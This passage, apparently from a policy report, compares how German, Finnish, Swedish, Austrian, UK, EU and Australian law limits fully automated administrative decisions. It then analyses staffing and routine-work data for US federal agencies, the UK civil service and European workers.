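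A legal provision must permit automation, so legislators rather than agencies choose which procedures are suitable. For example, a treaty between the German states lets public broadcasters issue fee notices automatically. The clause, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* (Gesetze Bayern), repeats the ban on automating decisions that involve discretion or a margin of assessment. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) lists only these fee notices and vehicle registration as practical examples so far.

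Under section 35a, whether a decision may be automated therefore depends on whether the official has a choice, not on whether anyone can state the rule. For example, a statute may require a permit unless a "prevailing public interest" stands against it. The official has no choice once it is settled whether such an interest exists, and a court can review the answer in full, but nobody can write a program that defines the public interest. Some German scholars read section 35a as excluding such decisions anyway, while others reply that nothing in its legislative history supports this. An official may also have a choice on paper but none in practice, because internal guidelines bind every office to the same answer or only one outcome would be lawful. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that automation may be permissible in these cases.

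The codes for taxes and social benefits are looser and permit full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Tax offices use a risk filter to pick out the cases that need an official, and taxpayers can also bring one in by writing in a special field of the return. Bavaria's digital act of 2022 goes further and drops the ban on fully automating discretionary decisions. In exchange, it requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly for objectivity and appropriateness, and to offer people advice and hearings by non-digital means.

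### Finland, Sweden and Austria

Finland's amendments to its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 1 May 2023, come closest to the routine test. An agency may automate a decision if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. Hirvonen (2023) notes that the reform covers only "rule-based" automation. People must write the rules beforehand, so a model that has learned its rule from past decisions does not qualify. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, does not use AI that learns for its automated decisions.

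Old-age pensions fit this condition well, since entitlement depends largely on age and recorded earnings. The pension insurer Varma decides applications for them automatically (*Automated decision-making*). A 2022 proposal for the Finnish Immigration Service would have automated decisions classed as routine and left asylum claims to officials (IEU Monitoring, 2022).

The Finnish condition is still narrower than "routine" in the 2003 sense, because the agency must have written the rules down and taken responsibility for them. According to the Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making*, the agency makes a separate decision for each use of automation, setting out its grounds and the laws that apply.

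Sweden's general administrative procedure act is far more permissive. Since 1 July 2018 it has allowed one official, several officials together or an automated procedure to make a decision, and it does not limit automation to decisions without discretion. It left open whether municipalities such as Trelleborg could automate decisions, and parliament amended the local government act in 2022 to let them.

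Austria has moved in the same direction. Its law required a person to approve every decision, according to Parlament Österreich's notes to the draft amendment, *Erläuterungen*. On 23 September 2026 the lower house passed a law allowing fully automated decisions, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). The new law also allows agencies to pay some benefits without an application, which would remove several tasks from the list instead of automating them.

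Unlike the Finnish amendments, the Austrian law lets agencies use either written rules or AI. The minister responsible gave fee notices and general grants as examples (Cornelißen 2026, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*). Anyone who wants an official to review a decision must object within two weeks. Januschewsky (2026), in *KI-Bescheide in Österreich*, supports the idea of automated decisions but criticizes the law for making citizens request human review.

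### Data protection law and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a tax demand or a refused benefit does. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts, and for decisions authorised by a law that contains suitable safeguards. Public agencies mostly need the third exception, and Finnish Customs explains that Finland's amendments provide the legal basis for it. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data such as health records.

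Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency might avoid it by having an official approve whatever the software proposes. The Court of Justice of the EU made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it.

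The case concerned private companies, but Article 22 binds public authorities too. If a benefits agency's software scores claimants for fraud and caseworkers stop payments almost whenever the score is high, the score may count as the decision. Under the task framework, the calculation would be the same routine task whether caseworkers always followed the score or never did. The ruling also creates uncertainty, because it is easy to establish whether an official took part but not how heavily the official relied on a score. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite a commentator who thinks this uncertainty weakens legal protection.

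The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has now relaxed it. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general prohibition with permission subject to safeguards (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). An agency must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Under the same part of the act, *Data protection and privacy*, a minister can define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

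The stricter rules still cover sensitive data, according to the National Law Review, so the relaxation does little for a disability claim that depends on medical reports, but it matters more for licences and fees. British benefits law has also allowed a computer to make decisions since 1998, provided an official is responsible for operating it.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 classes as high-risk any AI system that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The duties for such systems include logging, risk management and oversight by people who are aware of automation bias.

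These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They will now apply to the category that includes benefit systems from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

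The EU AI Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt and MiDAS used fixed rules to divide, compare and subtract, so similar systems in Europe would probably fall outside the act. The Dutch childcare model would be covered because it learned from past applications. The act also exempts AI that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents, unless it profiles people. Its strictest requirements therefore apply to software that does non-routine work, although Robodebt and MiDAS, two of the worst failures, did routine work.

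### Australia after Robodebt

Australia has no general statute on automated decisions. Parliament instead authorises automation in individual laws. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances of primary legislation that do so, only some of which include safeguards.

The Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The government accepted all 56 recommendations at least in principle, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported, and held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. It has since assigned the Attorney-General to lead the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, but has not enacted a framework.

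On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, announced in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). It would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is still consulting on its own safeguards.

The main limits come from guidance for the people who draft legislation. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) states that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under an act. The Office also warns drafters that Senate committees check whether any of the decisions are "discretionary or evaluative", and whether the software would apply fixed criteria where the law requires a judgement on the merits. The word "evaluative" covers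 cases the German wording misses, since judging what serves the public interest is evaluative even if the official then has no choice of outcome.

| Law | When an agency may decide without an official | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, general act | A legal provision permits it, with no discretion or margin of assessment | The wording of the statute |
| Germany, tax and benefits | Nothing in the case gives a reason for an official to handle it | The individual case |
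| Finland | Nothing needs case-by-case consideration, or an official has already assessed it | The individual case and rules written beforehand |
| Sweden, general act | No special condition | Other laws, including Article 22 |
| UK, data protection | Safeguards are in place, with stricter conditions for sensitive data | The kind of data and the person's remedies |
| Australia | The relevant act gives express authority | Parliament's decision |

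### Giving reasons, hearing the person and allowing an appeal

A task list records the work that leads to a decision. Administrative law also gives the person affected by the decision rights before and after it is made, and these rights can't be assessed by asking whether a machine could do a task.

An agency that refuses a claim usually has to state the facts and legal grounds it relied on. Writing these reasons is part of the last task in the disability claim, and a language model can write a clear refusal letter in seconds. But the letter must give the grounds that actually produced the decision. If one model refuses the claim and another drafts a plausible explanation from the file, the agency has breached this duty even though it has produced a letter. In February 2025, in a case about a credit check in Austria, the Court of Justice held that people can demand an understandable account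 of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

Whether an agency must hear a person before deciding a case depends on the result. Suppose software compares a claimant's income with the threshold for a benefit. If the income is below the threshold, the agency does not need to ask the claimant anything. If it is above, the agency may have to tell the claimant which figure it used and consider the reply, perhaps that the employer reported a bonus twice. The comparison is the same task in both cases, so any score assigned to it in advance is also the same. Finnish agencies make a similar distinction by outcome. A person can ask for a review of an automated refusal, and Finnish Customs does not automate sanctions.

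German law once treated the duties to hear people and give reasons as an obstacle to automation. Since 1976 it has allowed authorities to skip the hearing, and sometimes the reasons, for decisions made with the help of machines. Ludwigs and Velling describe these exceptions as part of the first stage of automation. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think the exception for hearings needs revision now that technology makes contact easier, and they cite a legal commentary that calls the exception for reasons dead law. By contrast, the 2017 reform requires authorities that automate decisions to consider relevant facts a person supplies that the automated procedure would miss. A form with fixed fields therefore needs a space where someone can write, for example, that their employer went bankrupt, and the agency needs a way to act on it.

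An appeal requires an official who can change the decision and a record of how the software reached it. Handling objections can use up much of the time that automation saves. Suppose an agency automates 10,000 decisions that used to take ten minutes each, which frees about 1,670 hours. If the automated notices lead an extra 5 per cent of people to object, and each objection takes two hours, officials spend 1,000 of those hours on objections. The routine share of the original service does not reflect this added work.

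*Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* (De Bellis, 2026) compares several legal systems and finds that most are strengthening human oversight and widening the duty to give reasons as automation spreads. The systems differ greatly on whether people can see the source code.

### The disability claim under German and Finnish law

The invented disability claim had five routine tasks and three non-routine ones. Suppose the statute requires the agency to pay anyone whose condition prevents them from working and whose income is below a threshold, so the official has no choice of outcome. The table shows whether software could do each task if no official were involved in the decision. In Germany the Social Code would govern this claim, but the general act is included because its wording looks stricter.

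| Task | Routine in 2003? | Germany, general act | Germany, Social Code | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the claim | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Verify identity | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Check income against a threshold | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Calculate the award | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Scan and file papers | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Interview the claimant | No | Pass | Probably fail | Fail |
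| Weigh conflicting medical evidence | No | Disputed | Fail | Fail |
| Decide the case and write the reasons | No | Disputed | Fail | Pass only after an official has assessed the evidence |

The five routine tasks pass every legal test. The general act does not clearly exclude automating even the hardest task in the claim, which is weighing two doctors' conflicting reports. The official has no discretion in this task, and a court could review the conclusion in full. On a literal reading, a machine could therefore weigh the reports if a legal provision permitted it. The broader reading would exclude this because no simple rule settles the matter. This dispute does not arise under the Social Code, because contradictory medical reports are plainly a reason for an official to handle the case.

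In Finland, an official would interview the claimant and settle the medical question. Software could then check the income, calculate the award and issue the decision. The official would still do the 150 minutes of interviewing and weighing evidence, plus any part of the final 75 minutes that requires judgement.

Both countries' tests apply to a decision as a whole, so one failed step prevents full automation. Under the Social Code, this claim would be a partly automated decision, with software able to do 45 of its 270 minutes. The UK study, however, let a service pass its cut-off with some non-routine tasks. Of its 201 decision-based services, 135 had at least one non-routine task, and a Finnish-style rule would probably require an official to take part in a typical case in most of them.

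Small changes to the statute change which decisions can legally be automated, without making any task easier or harder. If officials may overlook income slightly over the limit in cases of hardship, the income check begins a discretionary decision for everyone just above the threshold. If the statute instead requires the agency to accept a certificate from the claimant's own doctor, the agency no longer needs to hold the interview or weigh the evidence, and the whole claim could legally be automated in both countries.

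### Human judgement or a human signature?

Critics can object that these laws do more to ensure that an official signs a decision than that the official exercises judgement. They place strict conditions on decisions made without an official but few on software that recommends a decision to one. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer observe that German law sets no strong barriers to such software, although officials may stop using their own discretion and accept whatever it recommends. An agency that can't meet the conditions of section 35a can instead have an official approve the software's decisions with a click.

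There is little evidence on how much review takes place, and what exists is not reassuring. Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could change the category, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. This does not prove that they failed to think, since the software might have been right or the staff might have lacked better information. Changing the category more often would not necessarily have helped either, as the American bail judges showed. But a reviewer who almost never disagrees with the software adds little protection unless the software is almost always right, and nobody had established that it was.

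Officials sometimes lack the power to disagree with an automated decision. Kate Chaney MP, who wrote the Australian bill, argues in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) that new tools for aged care and disability support leave people little capacity to override the computer. She is campaigning for a change in the law, so her account needs independent checking.

Reviewing only the decisions that people contest has a different weakness, because it relies on citizens to catch errors. The legal scholar Riikka Koulu and the sociologist Terhi Esko read all the statements that Finnish organisations and others submitted while the government drafted its law. They concluded that digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers, according to India Education Diary's *Empowering Citizens*. Austria's system also relies on citizens to object, within two weeks,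 and people who don't understand a notice are the least likely to do so in time.

Breaking the rules may also have mild consequences. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, a German decision automated without legal permission is unlawful but usually not void, and courts may disregard the error as a formal one. If a machine exercises discretion, the defect may be more serious and the decision may be void. It is unclear whether strict laws slow automation. *Automating Administrative Decisions in Europe and the United States* found no apparent correlation between countries' regulatory choices and how far their public bodies automate, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer attribute part of Germany's slow progress to restrictive law.

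The objection is strong, but a signature has some value even when the official adds little judgement, because it identifies someone whom a claimant, a manager or a court can question. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer connect this with the German constitutional idea that an unbroken chain of responsibility must link every use of state power to the voters. Legal limits can also stop a bad scheme even if no official spots the error, as the challenge to Robodebt showed.

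Courts and legislators have started to consider whether a person does more than sign a decision. The SCHUFA ruling made the influence of a score decisive, and British law now requires human involvement to be "meaningful". LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from London's local government innovation office, adds that reviews should be timely and reviewers competent. Germany's cabinet used the older rule, that a person makes the final decision, in its July 2026 plan for AI support in asylum and visa applications, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Bundeskabinett* (2026). That rule does not settle whether the person must read the interview transcript or only the software's summary.

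An agency could measure whether officials review automated proposals effectively by recording how long they spend on each file and how often they change the proposed outcome. It could also mix in test files where the proposal is deliberately wrong. If officials caught nine in ten of these errors, the review would be effective, but if they caught only one in ten, the decisions would in practice be automated, even if the statute classified them differently.

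## What has happened to routine work and staffing in government

If computers take over routine tasks, as the 2003 framework predicts, agencies should by now employ fewer people to do them. Staffing records offer a way to test this, because governments keep detailed counts of their employees by occupation and grade. They keep far fewer records of which staff use AI or how staff spend their time, so the decline in clerical jobs is easier to establish than its cause.

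### US federal agencies from 2019 to 2024

Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, followed US federal agencies through 23 quarters from early 2019 to late 2024. They started from AI exposure scores for occupations, which Felten, Raj and Seamans had published in 2021, and averaged them across each agency's staff. The exposure of agency i in quarter t is

A(i, t) = Σ w(i, o, t) × a(o),

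where a(o) is the score of occupation o and w(i, o, t) is the share of the agency's staff who work in it. They then compared the change in an agency's exposure from one quarter to the next with changes in its workforce over the same three months. The table shows what goes with a rise in exposure of one standard deviation, a common yardstick for the size of a change.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
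| Routine share (administrative, clerical and blue-collar jobs) | −1.42 percentage points |
| Expert share (professional and technical jobs) | +1.50 percentage points |
| Median salary divided by mean salary | +0.011 |

The last row is their measure of pay compression, since a ratio closer to 1 suggests that fewer people earn far more than the rest. These figures control for changes in the agency's size and in its staff's age, education, length of service and type of appointment. The link between exposure and the routine share is about 50% stronger with fewer of these controls.

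The 1.42 points are the difference between quarters in which an agency's exposure rose more and quarters in which it rose less, not a decline over the whole period. Agencies moved in different directions. The Air Force, the Navy and Veterans Affairs shifted steadily towards exposed occupations, while Agriculture and the Interior showed no clear trend. The Social Security Administration, which decides pension and disability claims, shifted away from exposed occupations and then partly back. The Army's exposure jumped in a single step in 2020, probably because it reorganised or changed how it classified jobs.

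The scores never change, so an agency's exposure changes only when its mix of occupations does. Giving every employee an AI assistant would not change an agency's exposure if its staff stayed the same. Replacing retiring clerks with lawyers would probably raise it, even if the agency used no AI. Pieroni and Rossello Roig acknowledge this and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

Federal agencies also used little generative AI for most of these years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the agencies it reviewed reported 32 uses of generative AI in 2023 and 282 in 2024, according to Federal News Network's *AI reprices public-sector knowledge work* (2026). Their total uses of AI rose from 571 to 1,110. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that use was still concentrated in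 a handful of large agencies in April 2026.

### Do the exposure scores produce the result?

The exposure measure and the routine share are calculated from the same staff counts, so arithmetic alone can make them move together. Suppose an agency has two kinds of staff, routine staff with an average score of L and experts with an average score of H. If the share of experts rises by Δs, exposure rises by (H − L) × Δs and the routine share falls by Δs. So whenever experts score higher than routine staff, exposure and the routine share must move in opposite directions.

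Suppose an agency has 40 clerks who each score 0 for AI exposure and 60 lawyers who each score 1, so its average exposure is 0.60. If five clerks retire and the agency replaces them with five lawyers, exposure rises to 0.65 and the routine share of staff falls from 40 to 35 per cent, although nobody has used AI. If clerks scored 1 and lawyers 0, the same change would lower exposure from 0.40 to 0.35, and a researcher would report that the routine share falls when exposure falls.

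The scores do rate professional jobs as more exposed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared several measures of AI exposure and found that the scores of Felten and his co-authors had the strongest correlation with wages, at 0.54. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) also found that these scores had the strongest link to salaries among the six models it compared. It attributes the link to the weight the scores give to verbal and explanatory abilities, which puts attorneys and educators among the most exposed occupations.

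The routine group in the federal data also includes blue-collar workers. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* found that more exposed occupations tend to involve less dull, dirty and dangerous work, so mechanics and warehouse staff probably have low exposure. If an agency closed a repair depot and hired analysts, its exposure would rise and its routine share would fall, whatever the reason for the closure.

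Pieroni and Rossello Roig reply that their data come from separate sources. Personnel classifications define the routine and expert jobs, while outside researchers produced the exposure scores. This rules out one kind of circularity, but the same hires and departures still drive both sides of the comparison.

They also repeated the analysis with the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* and obtained similar results. That test is weaker than it looks, because those scores also tend to be higher for better-paid jobs. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* reports a correlation of 0.83 between the scores of Felten and his co-authors and a measure of exposure to language models. In a more relevant check, they adjusted exposure for the average score of routine occupations, and the results held. Arithmetic may therefore not explain the whole pattern, but the adjusted measure still measures staffing, not AI use.

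The finding about experts depends on how they are defined. The link with exposure is stronger when experts are professionals with at least ten years' service, but it reverses when they are the top quarter of earners. Pieroni and Rossello Roig suggest that high earners include managers, whose work AI helps less. That may be true, but the data do not record AI use, so they cannot confirm it.

Researchers could test the idea more directly with the inventories of AI uses that federal agencies now compile. They could compare offices that introduced a particular tool with similar offices that did not, using staff counts from before and after. If an agency automated its letter-writing in 2024, for example, its typing and correspondence jobs should then change in a way that those at similar agencies don't.

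### Why agencies may adjust differently from firms

Pieroni and Rossello Roig also offer a model of how agencies respond to AI. As in the 2003 model, software is a perfect substitute for people in routine tasks and makes experts more productive. If N_L is the number of routine staff, N_H the number of experts and A the amount of AI, the agency completes

- routine work equal to φ_L × N_L + φ_A × A, up to the amount of routine work that needs doing
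- expert work equal to φ_H × N_H × (1 + σA).

The φ terms measure how much each person or unit of AI can do, and σ measures how much AI helps experts. The limit on routine work is a useful addition to the 2003 model because a public agency does not get more cases when processing them becomes cheaper.

The model differs from a model of a firm mainly in who makes the decisions and what they want. An agency director values a larger budget and staff as well as good performance, and dislikes political trouble over AI. Elected politicians want better services at lower cost, but they also fear opposition from unions and the public, and they lose support when staff numbers visibly rise or fall. The politicians decide how much AI the agency may use and how many jobs it must protect, and the director then chooses within those limits.

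| | Private firm | Government agency in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Can rise or fall with the value of the work | Follows fixed scales |
| Jobs | Managers can cut them | Rules or political promises set a minimum |
| Technology | Managers buy what pays | Procurement and politics set a maximum |

Suppose an agency must process 10,000 forms a month, and each of its 50 clerks handles 200. One unit of software handles 1,000, so it could replace five clerks, but the agency has promised to keep at least 40. Those 40 clerks process 8,000 forms, which leaves enough for only two units of software. Any further software is useful only if it helps the agency's experts, so the agency hires more experts. The share of experts on staff then rises mainly because of new hiring, with few dismissals.

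Fixed pay makes software more attractive to government agencies. In the 2003 model, the wage for routine work falls to match the price of the machine, but a civil servant's salary stays on a fixed scale. An agency therefore has a stronger financial reason than a firm to replace clerks, but is less able to do so. During a budget squeeze, Pieroni and Rossello Roig expect agencies that cannot cut routine staff to buy AI as a politically acceptable alternative to hiring. They also think job protection can improve services where AI is unreliable, because staff remain to catch its errors, and suggest that protection could decline as agencies complete successful projects.

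Some of these predictions restate the model's assumptions. Its equations allow AI only to replace clerks and help experts, but software took a larger role in a non-routine task when a Swiss trial used it to place refugees. The pay prediction also does not always hold. The model implies that the median salary rises relative to the mean when an agency keeps its routine staff and hires more experts, but if 60 clerks earn $40,000 and 40 experts earn $100,000, hiring ten more experts lowers the ratio of median to mean from 0.63 to 0.59. The paper does not compare agencies with firms, so the difference it proposes between them remains a reasonable hypothesis.

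The US government's staff cuts in 2025 showed how quickly politicians can remove the protection that the model assumes. The Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort linked to Elon Musk, imposed attrition targets, plans for layoffs and a hiring freeze, and cancelled contracts. That year, 348,219 people left federal employment and 116,912 joined, less than half the number who joined the year before, according to Government Executive (2026). The Pew Research Center put the net loss at nearly 238,000.

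These losses provide little evidence about automation. A hiring freeze leaves a post empty when its holder leaves, whether the post involves filing or deciding appeals. Government Executive reports lost institutional knowledge, vanished support functions and worker shortages, which would be surprising if machines had already taken over the work. The cuts also make federal records after 2024 harder to use as evidence, because anyone extending the series will have to separate the effect of AI from that of a much larger political shock.

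### What automation leaves in the job

Headcounts also don't show how automation changes the remaining jobs. Autor and Thompson compare two occupations that both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks stopped doing much of the basic bookkeeping but still solved problems in the accounts. Inventory clerks lost tasks that took some training, such as checking prices and compiling stock records, but still counted, weighed and shelved stock.

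| US occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson base their explanation on the idea that one worker must do all the tasks in a job that are not automated. Someone who cannot solve accounting problems cannot become an accounting clerk, even if software does the bookkeeping. By their explanation, automation left fewer people qualified for the accounting jobs and more for the inventory jobs.

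A study of 303 occupations compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to identify which tasks had disappeared and which were new. It rated a task as more expert if its description used words that are rare in everyday English and specific to a field, such as plumbing or ornithology terms. Rising expertise in an occupation went with higher pay and lower employment, and falling expertise with the reverse. Losing tasks went with lower employment, however expert the tasks were.

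These results help explain why routine occupations have shrunk in most rich countries while their pay has not consistently fallen. They also make it harder to predict what will happen to public employees from the routine share of their work, since two offices with the same share can move in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because more productive clerks met all the demand for bookkeeping.

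The part of the argument about pay does not apply directly to government. If software handles a benefits office's simple claims and the remaining work becomes harder, managers cannot easily pay an administrative officer more, but they can move the post to a higher grade. Rising expertise in government should therefore appear as fewer junior posts and more middle-ranking ones.

### Fewer junior staff in a larger British civil service

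The grades of the UK civil service have shifted in just this way.

| Grade | Share of staff, 2016 | Share of staff, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative assistants and officers | 37.9% | 24.5% |
| Executive officers | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| Higher and senior executive officers | 24.1% | 31.3% |
| Grades 6 and 7 (upper-middle managers and specialists) | 9.7% | 16.7% |
| Senior civil service | 1.2% | 1.5% |

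Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Statistics*, reports these figures from the government's annual release. The civil service had more than 224,000 administrative assistants and officers in 2010 and has about 119,000 now (Institute for Government, *Whitehall Monitor 2026*, 2026). Their number fell as the service shrank until 2016, and kept falling as the service grew again.

The decline in the lowest grade fits the task framework, because the government estimates that routine tasks take 62 per cent of an administrative assistant's time. Executive officers, the next grade up, fit it less well. The estimate for them is 48 per cent, yet their share of staff has hardly changed in ten years. Automation may have reached them later, or the estimate may count as routine some work that is harder to automate than it looks.

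Promotions given in place of pay rises would look the same in the statistics as a move to more difficult work. When inflation eroded salaries, departments advertised posts at higher grades and promoted people sooner to keep them. Jack Worlidge of the Institute for Government, an independent think tank, calls this "grade inflation" and considers it the major cause of the shift. He also sees clear evidence that administrative work has been automated at the Department for Work and Pensions and the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, according to Markson (2025), in *Civil Service Statistics*.

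Differences between departments support the idea that the decline in junior staff has more than one cause. The share of junior staff has fallen in every department since 2010, but by 27 percentage points at the Ministry of Justice and only 4 at the Department of Health and Social Care. Many of the Ministry of Justice's staff work in prisons, where software has not replaced them. Separating automation from regrading would require comparing the work done in the same post before and after its grade changed. If an administrative officer was regraded as an executive officer but kept entering the same data, the statistics would show a rise in skill that had not happened.

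The civil service has grown overall despite losing junior posts. It had 520,440 full-time equivalent staff in the third quarter of 2025, 35 per cent more than at its low point in 2016. *Civil service headcount rises to 524,000* (Markson, 2026) reports that the figure was 524,000 by March 2026, the highest since 2005. The ONS's *Public sector employment, UK* (2026) counts people rather than full-time equivalents, so its totals are higher. It shows 557,000 civil servants in June 2026, down 1,000 in three months, the first quarterly fall since June 2021.

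Most of these changes have little to do with technology. The civil service grew after 2016 mainly because of Brexit and the pandemic. The Home Office took on 9,100 people in the year to March 2024, probably in large part to process a record backlog of asylum claims, and only 3,025 the year after. HM Revenue and Customs does a large volume of rule-based calculation, yet it added 2,960 staff in the year to late 2025, and a senior official told Parliament that it was hiring to tackle fraud and error. Checking unusual cases is the kind of work that still needs people after automation, and a government can choose to do more of it.

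The occupations that build and run systems have grown fastest. The number of civil servants in the digital and data profession has risen by 152 per cent since 2016, compared with 31 per cent in operational delivery, the staff who run services such as benefits and prisons. Better record-keeping accounts for part of both increases, but the difference fits the shift towards software designers that Zouridis and colleagues described in Dutch agencies.

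### Plans for a smaller service

The government wants to reverse the growth. Departments agreed in 2025 to cut their administration budgets by 16 per cent by 2029–30, which the Institute for Government estimates could require about 40,000 job cuts (Markson, 2026, *SR25 admin efficiency savings could require 40,000 job cuts, think tank estimates*). That is about one post in 13.

Time savings from AI would not easily cover this. Users in the UK's Copilot trial reported saving 26 minutes a day, about 6 per cent of a working day. If every civil servant saved that much and departments used all the saved time to reduce staffing, the civil service could cut about 30,000 posts. Both assumptions are optimistic. More than half of civil servants work in operational delivery, where many have jobs unlike those in the trial. A department also can't easily cut a post by saving 17 people 26 minutes each,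 unless it can divide their remaining work among 16 people.

So far, departments have slowed growth mainly by hiring less. The number of people joining the service fell by more than 30 per cent in the year to March 2025. Voluntary exits have since quadrupled in a year, but total departures fell and turnover reached a five-year low, according to Civil Service World's *Civil Service Statistics* (2026). The effects of recruitment freezes and voluntary exits depend on who would have joined or who chooses to leave, which has little to do with how routine a post is. A department could lose its scarce caseworkers and keep clerks whose tasks software could do. The Institute for Government says the government has repeatedly delayed the workforce plan meant to set out the size and mix of staff it needs.

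### More routine work in fewer routine jobs

European survey data show that the work inside jobs has changed, which counts of jobs by grade or occupation do not capture. *Fewer routine jobs but more routine work*, a study by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, tracked repetitiveness and standardisation in the 15 countries that belonged to the EU in 1995 over the next 20 years. Both are measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Repetitiveness covers monotonous tasks, short repeated tasks and repeated hand or arm movements. Standardisation covers numerical targets and precise quality standards.

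| Change from 1995 to 2015, in points | Repetitiveness | Standardisation |
|---|---|---|
| Because the mix of occupations changed | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Reported by workers overall | +2.2 | +5.8 |
| Implied change within occupations | +3.7 | +6.8 |

The first row agrees with the 2003 framework, since employment in the most routine occupations declined. But work within occupations became more routine, which more than offset that decline. Managers, professionals and clerical staff were among the groups reporting the largest increases in routine work, and earlier research had considered many of these jobs to be at low risk of automation. The data cover the whole economy rather than government alone, and they end in 2015, before generative AI.

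Eurofound suggests that computers may have replaced some people in routine work and made the work of those who remain more standardised. Computers process standardised information, so workers must supply it in a standard form. Performance benchmarks and quality management systems, which Eurofound notes have also spread to the public sector, probably added to this standardisation.

Standardised work, like repetitive work, is not always routine in the 2003 sense, but a quality standard can make it more routine by adding explicit rules. If managers require every interview to cover the same 20 questions and every answer to fit one of five boxes, they have written down much of what an interviewer used to decide.

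This affects any forecast based on routine shares. In the invented disability claim, the interview was one of three non-routine tasks. If the agency replaces it with a scored questionnaire, six of the eight tasks are routine and the share rises from 0.625 to 0.75, the cut-off for "highly automatable" in the UK study of services. The share rises without any improvement in technology or change in the claimants' conditions, and the agency loses whatever an interviewer might have learned by asking a question that was not on the form.

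According to Eurofound, managers also made work more routine before earlier waves of automation. Factories divided work into simple, timed steps (Taylorism) and offices introduced bureaucratic procedures before machines took over many of the resulting tasks. Eurofound warns that the routinisation of professional work may prepare it for automation in the same way, and that current task lists may not be a very solid basis for predicting which jobs are at risk.

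Forecasts are also hard to check afterwards if managers simplify tasks before automating them. If a government reads that a licensing service is 80 per cent routine, turns the remaining judgements into tick-boxes and then automates the whole service, the forecast will appear to have been correct. But machines will not have taken over the tasks it classed as non-routine, because managers replaced those tasks with different ones. Only a record of what officials did before the change would show what applicants lost.
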